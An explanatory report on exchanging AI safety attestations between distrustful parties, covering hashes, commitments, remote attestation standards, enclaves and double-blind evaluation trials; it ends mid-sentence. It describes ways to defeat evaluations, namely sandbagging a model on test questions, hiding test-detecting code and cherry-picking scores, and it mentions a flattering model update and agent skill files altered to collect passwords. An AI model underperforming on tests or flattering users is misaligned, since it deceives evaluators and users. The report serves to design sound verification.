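# Confidential transmission of AI safety attestations between parties that do not fully trust one another

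## What is sent, who distrusts whom, and the basic tools

AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as planning a biological attack or breaking into computer networks. Regulators, customers, competitors and foreign governments may want to know the results. A safety attestation is a signed statement of fact about a model, a test of it, or the computers it ran on. Such a statement is hard to make convincing when the sender has secrets to protect and the receiver has reason to suspect a lie.

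Suppose developer A and its rival B have agreed that neither will release a model that scores 20 or more out of 100 on a test of dangerous knowledge. A has a new model and must show B that the model scored below 20. B wrote the test questions and keeps them secret. A keeps secret the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the model. A is the prover, the party that makes a claim and holds the secrets behind it. B is the recipient, the party that must decide whether to believe the claim. Many writers on arms control call the recipient the "verifier".

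Sending only the score would not prove the result, because anyone can type a number into a message. A also needs B's questions to run the test.

If B sends the questions to A, A could train on them, deliberately or by accident. If the test measures dangerous capabilities, A may be tempted to train the model to do badly on those particular questions while keeping the underlying ability. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives this as a reason to hide a test's content from the developer. The questions themselves may also be hazardous. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may need to contain some of that knowledge.

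A could instead send B the weights. B could then run the test in private, but would also have a working copy of a model that cost A tens of millions of dollars or more to train. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving a leading model's weights in readable form to protect a benchmark.

In most outside testing today, the model stays on the developer's servers and the evaluator sends questions through an API, the interface that paying customers use. For B this is not much better than handing over the questions, since A's servers receive them in plain text. B also cannot see which model is answering. Some developers promise to keep no copy of what certain customers send, but B cannot check this. Worry about such leaks is why the makers of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI held back their fully private questions from OpenAI's o3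 model, which was tested only on a "semi-private" set. The worry has some basis, since Xu and colleagues (2024), cited by Trask and colleagues, found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in the training of roughly half of the 31 models they examined.

### Secrets on both sides

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this bind the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let P_A be the information that A wants to keep from B, and R_B the information that B needs from A to carry out the test. There is a privacy problem if the two overlap:

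P_A ∩ R_B ≠ ∅

The problem is mutual if the same holds in the other direction, so that P_B ∩ R_A ≠ ∅ as well.

A's private set contains the model's weights, architecture, training methods and data, and the details of its safeguards. B needs some of this information, and must at least know which version of the model it is testing. B's private set contains the questions and the scoring method. A has no direct use for the questions, but it does need to know that B's staff are staying within agreed bounds and are not, for instance, trying to extract the weights through carefully chosen queries. The simplest way for A to be sure of that is to watch everything B types, which exposes the questions.

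The definition counts assurances as information, so a party may be able to accept an assurance about a secret instead of access to it. B may not need the weights if it can be sure that the score came from them, and A may not need to see the questions if it can be sure that only the score will leave the test. Most technical schemes in this area try to make this substitution.

Some people doubt that evaluators should keep their tests secret. Outsiders cannot criticise a test they cannot see, and a developer who knows the test can help improve it. After the evaluator ARC (now METR) audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped ARC find more concerning behaviour had it known more about the method. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne answer that an accreditation body could vouch for the quality of secret tests, and that deeper access to the model would bring much of the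 benefit of collaboration. Their answer seems strongest for cases like A's, where the developer wants a low score and so is a poor partner in designing the test.

They also draw a comparison with Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that recognised the official emissions test from steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The company could write that software because it knew the test procedure in detail. An AI developer would need less ingenuity, since it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the system throughout.

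### What the message contains and who receives it

A's score is a test result, which links a model, a test and a number. A compute declaration is a statement of which AI computers a party owns or what it ran on them, and the secrets at risk are different. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that inspectors who count the chips in a data centre could also learn about the vulnerabilities of the hardware and the building's security systems. A certificate is a statement by an assessor or authority that a model or company has met some requirement. The assessor can keep the evidence, in which case the recipient has to rely on the assessor's competence and honesty.

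How much the parties distrust each other, and which has more leverage, depends on who they are. Arrangements between a developer and an outside evaluator are usually voluntary, and a developer who dislikes the evaluator's terms can refuse them. So in practice the developer's secrets are carefully protected, while the evaluator's are protected only by a promise. A regulator can compel a developer to take part, which may reverse the imbalance. A badly drafted duty to submit to testing could put even the developer's model weights at risk.

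Rival states have no court above them, and each has to assume that the other will attack the verification system. Harack thinks that confidential computing, the commercial technology that lets chips process data while keeping it hidden from the machine's owner, is probably good enough for commercial models but was not designed to withstand attacks by a great power. A subtler danger is that a state that helps design the system could plant a backdoor in it and later feign compliance. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open, with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw.

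In any of these relationships an intermediary may stand between prover and recipient: a person, an institution, a machine or a public record.

### Four questions to ask of an attestation

Suppose that B now receives a message that reads "Model M scored 17", with A's signature. Before relying on it, B has to settle four things:

1. Who made the statement?
2. Which exact model or machine does it concern?
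3. Who can read what, both in the message and in the evidence behind it?
4. Is the statement true, and is it complete?

A digital signature can show who issued an attestation. But *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing the replies of hosted language models, acknowledges that if the issuer is malicious, or the recipient trusts the wrong issuer, the attestation proves only that this issuer signed it.

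Identifying the model is harder than it looks, because the system behind a name like "Model M" can change. In April 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became oddly flattering after an update, and the company reversed the change within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tracked the configuration code that OpenAI attaches to its replies. They collected 69,600 observations over two months across six model names, and found that no name, not even a dated "snapshot" version, reliably pointed to one configuration. They split every safety claim into two assertions: that some system was tested and showed the property, and that the system now in use is that same system. If the second assertion is false,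 the claim is useless even when the first is true.

A computer can check authorship, identity and access by arithmetic, because they depend on relations among keys and files. It cannot check the truth of a signed claim this way, because that depends on what happened before anyone signed. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), the web standard for digital licences and diplomas, defines verifying a credential as establishing that it is an authentic and current statement of its issuer. Under this definition, verification implies nothing about whether the credential's claims are true.

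*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes writing a condition as a logical formula, translating it into polynomial equations and attaching a proof that the equations hold. A recipient can check the proof without trusting the prover or repeating the computation. With such a proof, B could confirm that a certain program, run on a certain file, printed 17, but not whether the questions in the program measure danger or whether the model was hiding what it knew.

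An attestation can also be incomplete, even when its signature is valid and its score is real. Trask and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues (2025), who found that one leading lab tested 27 private variants of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the top scorer. A could do the reverse with a danger test by testing 27 variants, signing the lowest score and not disclosing the rest.

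*AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) distinguishes integrity, which cryptography can guarantee, from truthfulness, which needs outside checks. It argues that signatures still make deception riskier, because a false claim can later be proved rather than merely disputed. This matters most where someone can punish the liar, and may matter much less between rival states.

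### The basic tools

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. The same file always gives the same hash, nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can find two files that share one. If A publishes the hash of its weights, B can later check whether a given file is exactly the one A hashed. This hash covers only the weights, though, and Ristea and Mavroudis count hidden instructions, safety filters and serving software among the parts that can change a model's behaviour.

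A hash does not necessarily hide its input. Suppose A sends B the hash of its score, a whole number from 0 to 100, and plans to reveal the score later. B can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. In a 2012 post for the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, its chief technologist Ed Felten made the same point about Social Security numbers. There are only a billion possible numbers, and a laptop can hash them all in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee.

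The remedy is random padding. A picks a secret random number r, 256 bits long, joins it to the score and sends

c = H(r ‖ 17)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". To open c by guessing, B would have to try each of the 101 scores with each of 2²⁵⁶ values of r, about 10⁷⁹ combinations in all, which no computer will ever do. When the time comes, A reveals r and 17, and B repeats the calculation and compares. The padding has to stay secret until then. If A sent r along with c, B would be back to 101 guesses.

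The value c is a commitment. It hides its content, and A cannot later open it to a different score, because that would take a second input with the same hash. A can still commit to a false score, so the commitment does not show that the score is true. Commitments also fix the order of events. If A commits to its weights before B supplies the questions, A cannot adjust the model to the test. B can likewise commit to the questions before seeing any results, so that it cannot pick harder ones afterwards.

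To sign digitally, A needs two linked keys, one private and one public. A signs with the private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. B must also know that the public key is really A's, and usually learns this from a statement signed by someone else, whose own key must be vouched for in turn. The chain ends at a root of trust, the key or component that must be trustworthy for the rest of the chain to be reliable.

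A could also send B a validly signed but outdated report, such as one from last year about a less dangerous model. To prevent this, B sends a nonce, a random number used once, and A must include it in the text that it signs. B then knows that A signed the reply after the request. The test results in the reply could still be a year old unless the machine that ran the test also took the nonce as input.

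Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It keeps eavesdroppers from reading B's questions on their way to A, but A can still read them, because A has to unscramble them before an ordinary computer can run the model on them.

A transparency log is a public record to which entries can be added but not secretly changed or removed. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a 2026 internet standard by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes how an issuer submits a signed statement and the log's operator adds it and returns a receipt. Anyone with the receipt can check that the entry is there. The main fraud to guard against is equivocation, where the operator shows different versions of the record to different people. Entries can be encrypted, so A could log its test results without publishing them. If A had been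 required to log every test before running it, 27 entries and only one reported score would look suspicious. However, a test that A never logs leaves no trace, and Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that transparency makes dishonest issuers accountable but does not stop them.

Two more elaborate tools address the dilemma directly. One is an enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that the machine's owner cannot read it. A can put its weights there and B its questions without either party reading the other's secret, but both must trust the chip's manufacturer.

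A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. With one, A could prove that the score inside its commitment is below 20 without revealing that it is 17.

### Two meanings of "attestation"

The word "attestation" causes confusion because hardware engineers and product certifiers use it differently. Birkholz and colleagues quote both official definitions. In hardware engineering, attestation is a process in which a device signs measurements stored in its hardware and someone else checks them. In product certification, it is a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met.

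A hardware attestation is a report, signed by a chip, that identifies the software the chip has loaded. In the running example, it might read "this chip has loaded the program with hash X". The safety attestation that B wants would read "the model with hash W scored 17 on the questions with hash Q". For the hardware attestation to support the safety attestation, the program with hash X must be the agreed test program, and it must sign its result, together with W, Q and B's nonce, using a key that exists only inside the enclave.

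B must also know what program X does. Trask and colleagues note that a hash shows only that the enclave is running some fixed software. To learn which software, B or someone B trusts has to read the source code, rebuild the program and get the same hash. If B skips this step, A can load a program that prints 17 for any model, and every signature will still verify.

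## Standards for passing evidence through an intermediary

B may not have the skill to check a hardware attestation, which requires knowing which chips are genuine, which software versions have known flaws and what the test program does. B could give that work to a specialist. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) describes the roles and messages this requires. The document, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, supplies a common vocabulary and leaves the message formats to others.

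In this vocabulary, an attester produces evidence, a set of claims about its own state. A verifier appraises the evidence against a policy and signs an attestation result. A relying party uses the result to decide, for example, whether to let a machine onto a network or send it health records.

B is the relying party, and the verifier is an intermediary, here called C. (In arms control, "verifier" refers to B instead.) The attester is a machine belonging to A, the prover, but its evidence is useful to B only if A cannot forge it. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues note that in many cases the device's owner must not be able to alter the part that takes the measurements or extract its signing key.

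C also depends on other people. The manufacturer vouches that the signing key sits in genuine hardware, someone supplies the hashes of approved software, and C's owner writes the appraisal policy. B needs only C's public key, which is much simpler than tracking every chipmaker. But anyone who can tamper with the policy or the list of approved hashes can get C to sign a favourable result for a bad machine. A and B therefore have to agree on both who runs C and who writes its policy.

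### Two routes from A to B

In the passport model, A carries C's verdict to B, much as a traveller carries a passport from the issuing office to the border.

1. C sends A's machine a nonce.
2. The machine signs its evidence: the nonce, the score, and hashes of the test program, the weights and the questions. A sends this to C.
3. C checks the signature and compares the hashes with the approved ones.
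4. C signs a result, such as "meets the policy", and returns it to A.
5. A shows the result to B, who checks C's signature and applies a policy of its own.

C sees all the evidence, while B sees only what C wrote. A can store the result and show it to other recipients without C knowing, although recipients who compare what they received can tell that they hold the same document. C can block A by refusing to answer.

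This route is weak because A decides what reaches B. A could run the first four steps 27 times and pass only the lowest score to B. C would notice the 27 requests, but the model does not require C to mention them.

The background-check model works the way an employer checks an applicant's references.

1. C creates a nonce, and B passes it on to A's machine.
2. The machine signs its evidence, and A sends the evidence to B.
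3. B forwards the evidence to C without processing it.
4. C appraises the evidence and returns a result to B.
5. B applies its own policy.

A cannot suppress a bad verdict here, because the verdict goes straight to B. A could still run the test repeatedly after receiving the nonce and send only the best evidence, unless the machine counts its runs or hides the score from A.

This route reduces A's privacy, because C learns that B is asking about A, and when. B also holds the evidence, and a competitor is unlikely to forward it without reading it. The machine should therefore encrypt the evidence so that only C can read it. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues expect this kind of protection, which denies access to a party that only relays the evidence. B could also discard a favourable result and tell others that A failed. In one variant, B returns the result to A for use elsewhere, but a hostile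 B has little reason to do so.

C reads everything on both routes, so A may want proof that C's machine is sound before sending anything. C can provide this proof by acting as an attester first. One side always has to go first, with evidence it can safely show to a party it does not yet trust. This should usually be C, because its software contains fewer secrets than A's model.

### How old is the evidence?

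On the background-check route, B knows when it passed on the nonce, so it can put an upper limit on the age of the machine's signature using only its own clock. On the passport route, C can tell from its own nonce that the evidence is newly signed, but B has to send A a second nonce to know that A is answering now.

Neither nonce gives the date of the test. For that, C has to add two intervals and compare the total with a limit:

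(t_appraised − t_nonce) + (t_signed − t_score) < limit

C measures the first interval, from sending the nonce to appraising the evidence. A's machine reports the second, from producing the score to signing it. If the first is two minutes, the second is 40 days and the limit is 30 days, C should reject the evidence even though the nonce is recent.

C has to rely on the machine's report of the 40 days. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out that many enclaves today have no trustworthy clock, because their only clock is outside the enclave. It seems safer to require the machine to take in the nonce before the test begins.

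A distributor can periodically send everyone a new value to use in place of a separate nonce for each exchange, and each machine includes the latest value in its evidence. This saves messages when there are many machines. However, an attacker who can tamper with these values can keep everyone in the same period indefinitely, so that old evidence passes as current. Protecting the messages against alteration does not stop an attacker from delaying them. Rival states would have to agree on who runs the distributor and how its messages travel.

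### Receipts from a public log

If B requires every certificate from C to appear in a transparency log, C and A will find it harder to show different certificates to different people. The IETF's design for such logs is called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). The log's operator checks C's signature and applies a registration policy before adding the certificate and issuing a receipt. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues require operators to log the registration policy too, so that auditors can repeat the checks.

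The receipt proves inclusion with a short chain of hashes. The standard's own example concerns a log of eight entries. The log's software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs to get four values, then two, then one, and the operator signs a proof tied to that last value. The statement in the example is the eighth entry, and its receipt lists three hashes. To check it, B would:

1. hash the eighth entry and combine the result with the first listed hash, which stands for the seventh entry;
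2. combine that with the second hash, which stands for entries five and six;
3. combine that with the third hash, which stands for entries one to four.

If the operator's signature is valid for the final value, the entry is in the log. Checking this for a log of a million entries takes only about 20 hashes.

B can do all this offline, so the operator need not learn that B is interested in A. But an old receipt remains valid after C registers a correction, so B has to check the log to find out whether a newer statement exists.

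The operator may learn much about A. Even if C encrypts the body of the certificate, the header still identifies the issuer and the subject. For sensitive material, C can sign a hash of the certificate and send only that, with random padding if the contents are easy to guess, so the operator never receives the contents. The operator can still see when entries arrive and which ones concern the same subject. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues warn that such metadata could reveal the order in which someone built, signed and uploaded files. For an AI developer, that order might reveal its release schedule.

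An operator could also refuse to register a certificate. C can guard against this by using several logs, since one statement can carry several receipts. C can also choose to register only some certificates, so recipients should reject any certificate without a receipt from a log they trust. The receipt does not protect B if C's signing key leaks, because a thief could use the key to register forgeries.

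### Showing one field and hiding the rest

A must show B all of an ordinary signed certificate or none of it. Selective disclosure lets A reveal some fields and hide the others while C's signature remains valid. Commonly, as in the IETF's SD-JWT format, the issuer signs a list of commitments in place of the fields.

Suppose C issues the following certificate, and A wants to show only that the score was below the threshold of 20.

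| Field | Value | Does B see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | 9f3a… | No |
| Test name | Hazard-100 | No |
| Score | 17 | No |
| Below 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Date | 3 March 2026 | No |
| Issuer | C | Yes, from the signature |

For each field that A may hide, C picks a separate random number r and computes

d = H(r ‖ field name ‖ value)

C signs the list of these d values and gives A the list, the signature, the fields and the random numbers. A sends B the signed list and the random number, name and value for "Below 20". B computes one hash, finds it on the list and checks C's signature. Because of the padding, the other entries look like random numbers to B.

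C has to write the "Below 20" field when it issues the certificate. A cannot derive it from the score, because A can only open the commitment to 17 or leave it closed. For a recipient with a stricter threshold, such as 18, A would need another certificate or a zero-knowledge proof. Each answer also reveals information about the score. If B learns that the score is below 20 and later that it is not below 15, B knows it is between 15 and 19.

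In this example A has hidden too much. B learns only that C found that some model scored below 20 on some test on some day, and A could be showing the result for its smallest and weakest model. To rely on the certificate, B also needs the model hash, the test name and the date, which leaves the score as the only field that A can reasonably hide. The model hash does not reveal the weights, but it lets B recognise the same model elsewhere. C can prevent A from hiding too much by making some fields permanently visible. C should do the same with any caveat that A might prefer to leave out, such as "tested with safety filters on".

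Even when A hides some fields, recipients can tell that they were shown the same certificate, because its signature and list of hashes are the same each time. To prevent this, C could issue a batch of copies with fresh random numbers, one for each recipient. Machines can also use Direct Anonymous Attestation, which lets a device prove that it belongs to a large group of genuine devices without revealing which one it is. A could use it to keep B from identifying or counting its chips.

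### TRACE

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a specification that combines several of these standards. It defines a signed record of how an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks, ran on particular hardware. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, contributed TRACE to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. The foundation announced in August 2026 that it would govern the specification (Linux Foundation, 2026).

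The project published its first draft, *TRACE v0.1*, in June 2026 as a developer preview. The sample record in it describes a payments agent and contains:

- the agent's identity and the time of issue;
- the model's provider, name and version, and a hash of its weights;
- the type of hardware and a measurement of the software on it;
- a hash of the policy file and a note that the policy is in "enforce" mode;
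- the class of data, here "confidential";
- a hash of the transcript of the agent's calls to outside tools, and the number of calls, here three;
- details of how the software was built;
- a verifier's verdict, with the verifier's address and policy;
- a link to an entry in a public log;
- a public key.

The record's overall format is an IETF attestation token. Its verdict follows a draft from the same IETF work as RATS, and its log entry uses SCITT. A recipient can check the record without contacting the issuer, which suits the passport route.

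TRACE would not settle A's dispute with B, because the sample record covers what ran and under which rules but has no field for a test result. Several of the fields it does have require trusting whoever supplied them. The sample lists one of Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic's customers do not hold its weights, so the model's hash would presumably have to come from Anthropic rather than from a measurement on the customer's chip. The policy hash identifies a set of rules but does not show that they are good. The reference software enforces policy when the agent calls a tool, so the transcript would probably omit an action that took another path.

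OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, said that widespread use of TRACE would make it possible to limit what agents may do and to "prove what they actually did", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026). That claim seems too strong, because the record covers only what passes through the monitored software. The sample record also reveals the provider, model version, data class and policy version in the clear, with no means of hiding individual fields, although it shows tool calls only as a hash and a count.

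The sample's issue time is 23 June 2025, a year before the date in its log link. This is surely a slip, but a recipient who checked only the signature would miss it, which shows why freshness matters. The sample also contains no nonce. A recipient could ask the agent to sign one with the private key that matches the record's public key, which would show that the key's holder is present now but not that the record is recent.

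The Linux Foundation names AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research body in Abu Dhabi, as joint developers of TRACE. TII (2026) describes Microsoft as a supporter and the other four as founding collaborators. In its announcement, the foundation assigned the technical work to the Coalition for Secure AI, but Infosecurity Magazine later reported that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements. The foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks. The download count is weak evidence of use, since automated systems also download packages, and it does not show that anyone has relied on a TRACE record to make a decision.

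The foundation's governance is meant to keep any one vendor from controlling the standard, but a recipient still has to trust the chip's manufacturer as the root of trust. The first version mainly supports hardware from Intel, AMD and Nvidia.

### A relay that both sides trust

*Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (Leshin, Shah and Timmis, 2026) describes a much smaller system, built around a central server that both parties trust. It lets one AI agent assess changes in another agent's skill files, the text files that tell an agent how to do particular tasks. An edit could instruct the agent to collect passwords, for example, but the owner may not want to show the files to the agent assessing them.

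1. The asking agent requests an assessment from the server.
2. The assessed agent collects the request and receives a program from the server.
3. It runs the program on the old and new versions of its files. The program turns each version into a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning, and the agent sends the server the difference between the two lists.
4. The server converts the difference into a score for how much more, or less, the agent now seeks sensitive data, and sends the score to the asking agent.

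The evidence goes directly to the intermediary and the score goes directly to the asking agent, so neither agent handles a message meant for someone else. The asking agent never sees the files, and the assessed agent cannot simply report a good score. But the intermediary knows who is assessing whom and stores the scores. It could also withhold or invent a score, and neither agent could prove it.

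The scoring method worked fairly well in a small test. Leshin and colleagues wrote altered versions of 63 public skill files, giving 68 pairs. The method correctly identified the direction of the change in 91.2% of them, compared with 63.2% for a set of keyword rules. GPT-5.4 got all 68 right when shown the edits. The researchers prefer their own method for frequent monitoring because it is fast and gives the same score every time. It also protects confidentiality better, because a language model on the server would have to read the files.

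The assessed agent can still cheat by running the program on fake files or by leaving files out. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge this and intend the protocol for parties that already cooperate. They also leave nonces to future work, so an agent could probably resend the numbers from an earlier, harmless edit. Their live trial did not test the trust assumptions, since a single agent played both parts.

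## Testing a secret model with secret questions

A central server can relay an assessment only if A and B both trust whoever runs it. If there is nobody they both trust, they could instead run the test inside an enclave that outputs only the result.

Engineers designed enclaves for a simpler situation, in which one customer rents a computer from a cloud company and doesn't want to have to trust the company. The company could read the customer's data, or it could run some other program and send back false results. Trask and colleagues call these two concerns privacy and veracity.

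### How an enclave works

The chipmaker burns secret numbers into each chip during manufacture. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the chipmaker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The signatures no longer prove this if the secret numbers leak or if the chipmaker mishandles the keys it uses to sign certificates.

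The chip encrypts everything an enclave holds in memory with a different key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk.

Veracity depends on the signing key. As the machine starts up, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the test program. A common way to record these hashes is a running value:

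m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(next layer))

Changing any layer, or the order in which the layers load, changes the final value. The enclave also generates a new pair of encryption keys when it starts. The chip signs a report, called the hardware attestation, that contains the measurements and the new public key.

Before sending its questions, B would:

1. send a nonce and receive a report that contains it;
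2. check the chip's signature against the manufacturer's certificate;
3. compare every measurement with the value it expects;
4. if they all match, use the public key in the report to open an encrypted channel, and send the questions through it.

The fresh key ensures that only the enclave that produced the report can decrypt what B sends. Otherwise, A could show B a valid report from a real enclave but receive the questions on an ordinary computer.

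To know which measurements to expect, B or someone B trusts has to rebuild the software from source. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same file, bit for bit. Everyone who rebuilds it honestly then gets the same measurements, so one person publishing a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program.

Outsiders cannot rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's internal code, because Intel and AMD keep the source closed. B has to trust the chipmaker for these layers, as it already does for the signing key. B can at least refuse any chip whose firmware is older than a chosen version.

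Large AI models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), which need similar protection. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a signing key fused into each Blackwell GPU. The model's owner releases the key that decrypts the weights only after a verification service has checked the reports from both the GPU and the main processor.

The measurements describe the software at load time. If the operating system allowed remote login, an administrator could sign in after the report and change the program, so operating systems for enclaves leave out support for remote login, keyboards and screens. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would halt if an advanced model under test tampered with its own weights or surroundings, because the hash would no longer match. This seems doubtful, since a hash taken at load time does not change when memory changes later.

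### Two secrets on one machine

A and B need protection from each other as well as from the cloud company. The standard illustration is the millionaires' problem, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao posed in 1982. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. One of them starts an enclave that runs a short open-source program, which accepts two numbers, names the owner of the larger one, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the enclave's report and then send their numbers.

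This works because both millionaires can read the whole program. But A and B each need to hide their code, because the code that runs A's model reveals how A built it, and B's grading code reveals what B is looking for. Each side would have to approve code that it cannot read and that might leak its secrets.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has a partial solution. A may black out parts of its code as long as those parts call only functions on an agreed allowlist. The allowlist contains basic operations from public libraries, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and excludes anything that can open a network connection or write data where another program might send it out. A tool called syft-restrict checks the hidden parts against the allowlist and attests to the result. B still does not learn the valuable part of the code, which is how A has combined the operations,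 but does know that the hidden code has no direct way to send the questions anywhere. B can black out parts of its grading code on the same terms.

OpenMined's main software library, PySyft, manages the whole exchange:

1. A prepares its weights and the code that runs them, and B prepares its questions and grading code.
2. One of them starts an enclave and pays for it.
3. Each asks the enclave for a signed report and checks it.
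4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each uploads a mock version of its secret, with the same format but invented contents, for the other to practise on.
5. Each uploads its real secrets and its code, with any redactions.
6. Each reads the other's code and approves or rejects it.
7. If both approve, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party they chose beforehand.

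The enclave then shuts down and its memory key disappears.

Mock data had already proved useful in a simpler arrangement without an enclave. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 project in which researchers studied the recommendations of the French video platform Dailymotion. The researchers wrote their program using mock data, and Dailymotion reviewed it and ran it on the real data. They found that the platform did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos, and they never saw the real data.

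The allowlist protects the secrecy of B's questions better than it protects the accuracy of the result. Any neural network consists of permitted operations, including one that recognises dangerous questions and deliberately answers them badly. A could hide such a network in the redacted code, much as Volkswagen hid its test-detecting software. A could also supply a weaker model than the one it intends to release. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) lists among the benefits of enclaves that auditors know they are testing the correct weights, but this is true only if they have a trustworthy hash of those weights to compare with.

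The arrangement makes it harder for A to run a test many times and report only the best score. A cannot use B's questions without B's approval, so B knows about every run.

Data can also leak through the result. If A received the model's full answers, A's hidden code could copy B's questions into them using only permitted operations. It seems safest to send the answers to B alone, or to release very little to anyone. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 can carry at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7, bits of information. If B's hidden grading code could read A's weights, extracting a model with one billion 16-bit weights, or 16 billion bits, through the score would take about 2.4 billion runs.

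*auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a 2026 post about a prototype of this kind, recommends limiting the output to a single bit where possible by asking a yes-or-no question. The result of each run can then reveal at most one bit, whatever the code inside does, so nobody has to understand the code to rely on this limit. The limit covers only the official output, though, and an observer might still learn something from how long the computation takes.

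### The 2024 trial

In 2024 OpenMined tried the method with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. GPT-2, an old and freely available model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, stood in for the institute's confidential tests.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the set-up in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The enclave ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud, on an AMD processor and one Nvidia H100, the first GPU model to support this kind of protection. Microsoft and Nvidia ran the services that checked the hardware's reports, so neither Anthropic nor the institute controlled the machine or its attestation. Anthropic and the institute could both read a log of everything that happened in the project, but only the researcher who had started the run received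 the result.

Even as designed, the test did not keep everything secret. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, though not its questions, and the institute could see the model's full architecture. Revealing the architecture did not matter for GPT-2, but it would for a commercial model.

Beers and Toner report that the evaluation took under two hours once both assets were in the enclave. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that, with everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, or about 4%, and the rest was spent on human work. The two reported times may measure different things, though 28 minutes is also under two hours.

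The participants also said the process showed them too much technical detail. They wanted something like the lock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without listing the certificates behind it.

The trial mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation and approve it together. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial missed its central goal of having two organisations protect real secrets this way.

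### Gemini and the reserve questions

*Double Blind Evals*, by Trask and colleagues, describes a test with real secrets that Google DeepMind and four partners announced in August 2026. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights Google does not release. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The test used prompts that MLCommons keeps in reserve and that no model had processed before. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

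The evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded in January 2026 and led by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. AVERI encrypted the prompts before the test, then decrypted the model's answers, which its staff graded. The enclave ran in Google's own cloud, on an Intel processor and a single H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

Access was meant to be divided as follows.

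| Item | Google | AVERI | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No | No |
| Code that runs the model | Yes | In part | No |
| Test prompts | No | Yes | No |
| Model's answers | No | Yes | No |
| AVERI's findings | In a confidential report | Yes | No |

In a second test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to see whether the same model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

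Neither test led to a published score. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) says that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers, and that the partners published only the method. Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), gives no results either.

Even if AVERI had published a score, the enclave could not have fully verified it, because AVERI's staff graded the answers outside the enclave. A third party would have had to trust their judgement. According to MINT Research, Brundage said that AVERI took no payment for the work. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts credits for using their models, including from Google DeepMind.

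The test was also fairly small. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, so the model was more than a year old at the announcement. It was the fastest and cheapest of its family and fitted on one GPU. *Double Blind Evals* has 30 authors, all from organisations that took part, and half list Google as an affiliation. The paper reports no attempt by an outsider to break the system.

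Trask and colleagues are open about three respects in which the test fell short of their design:

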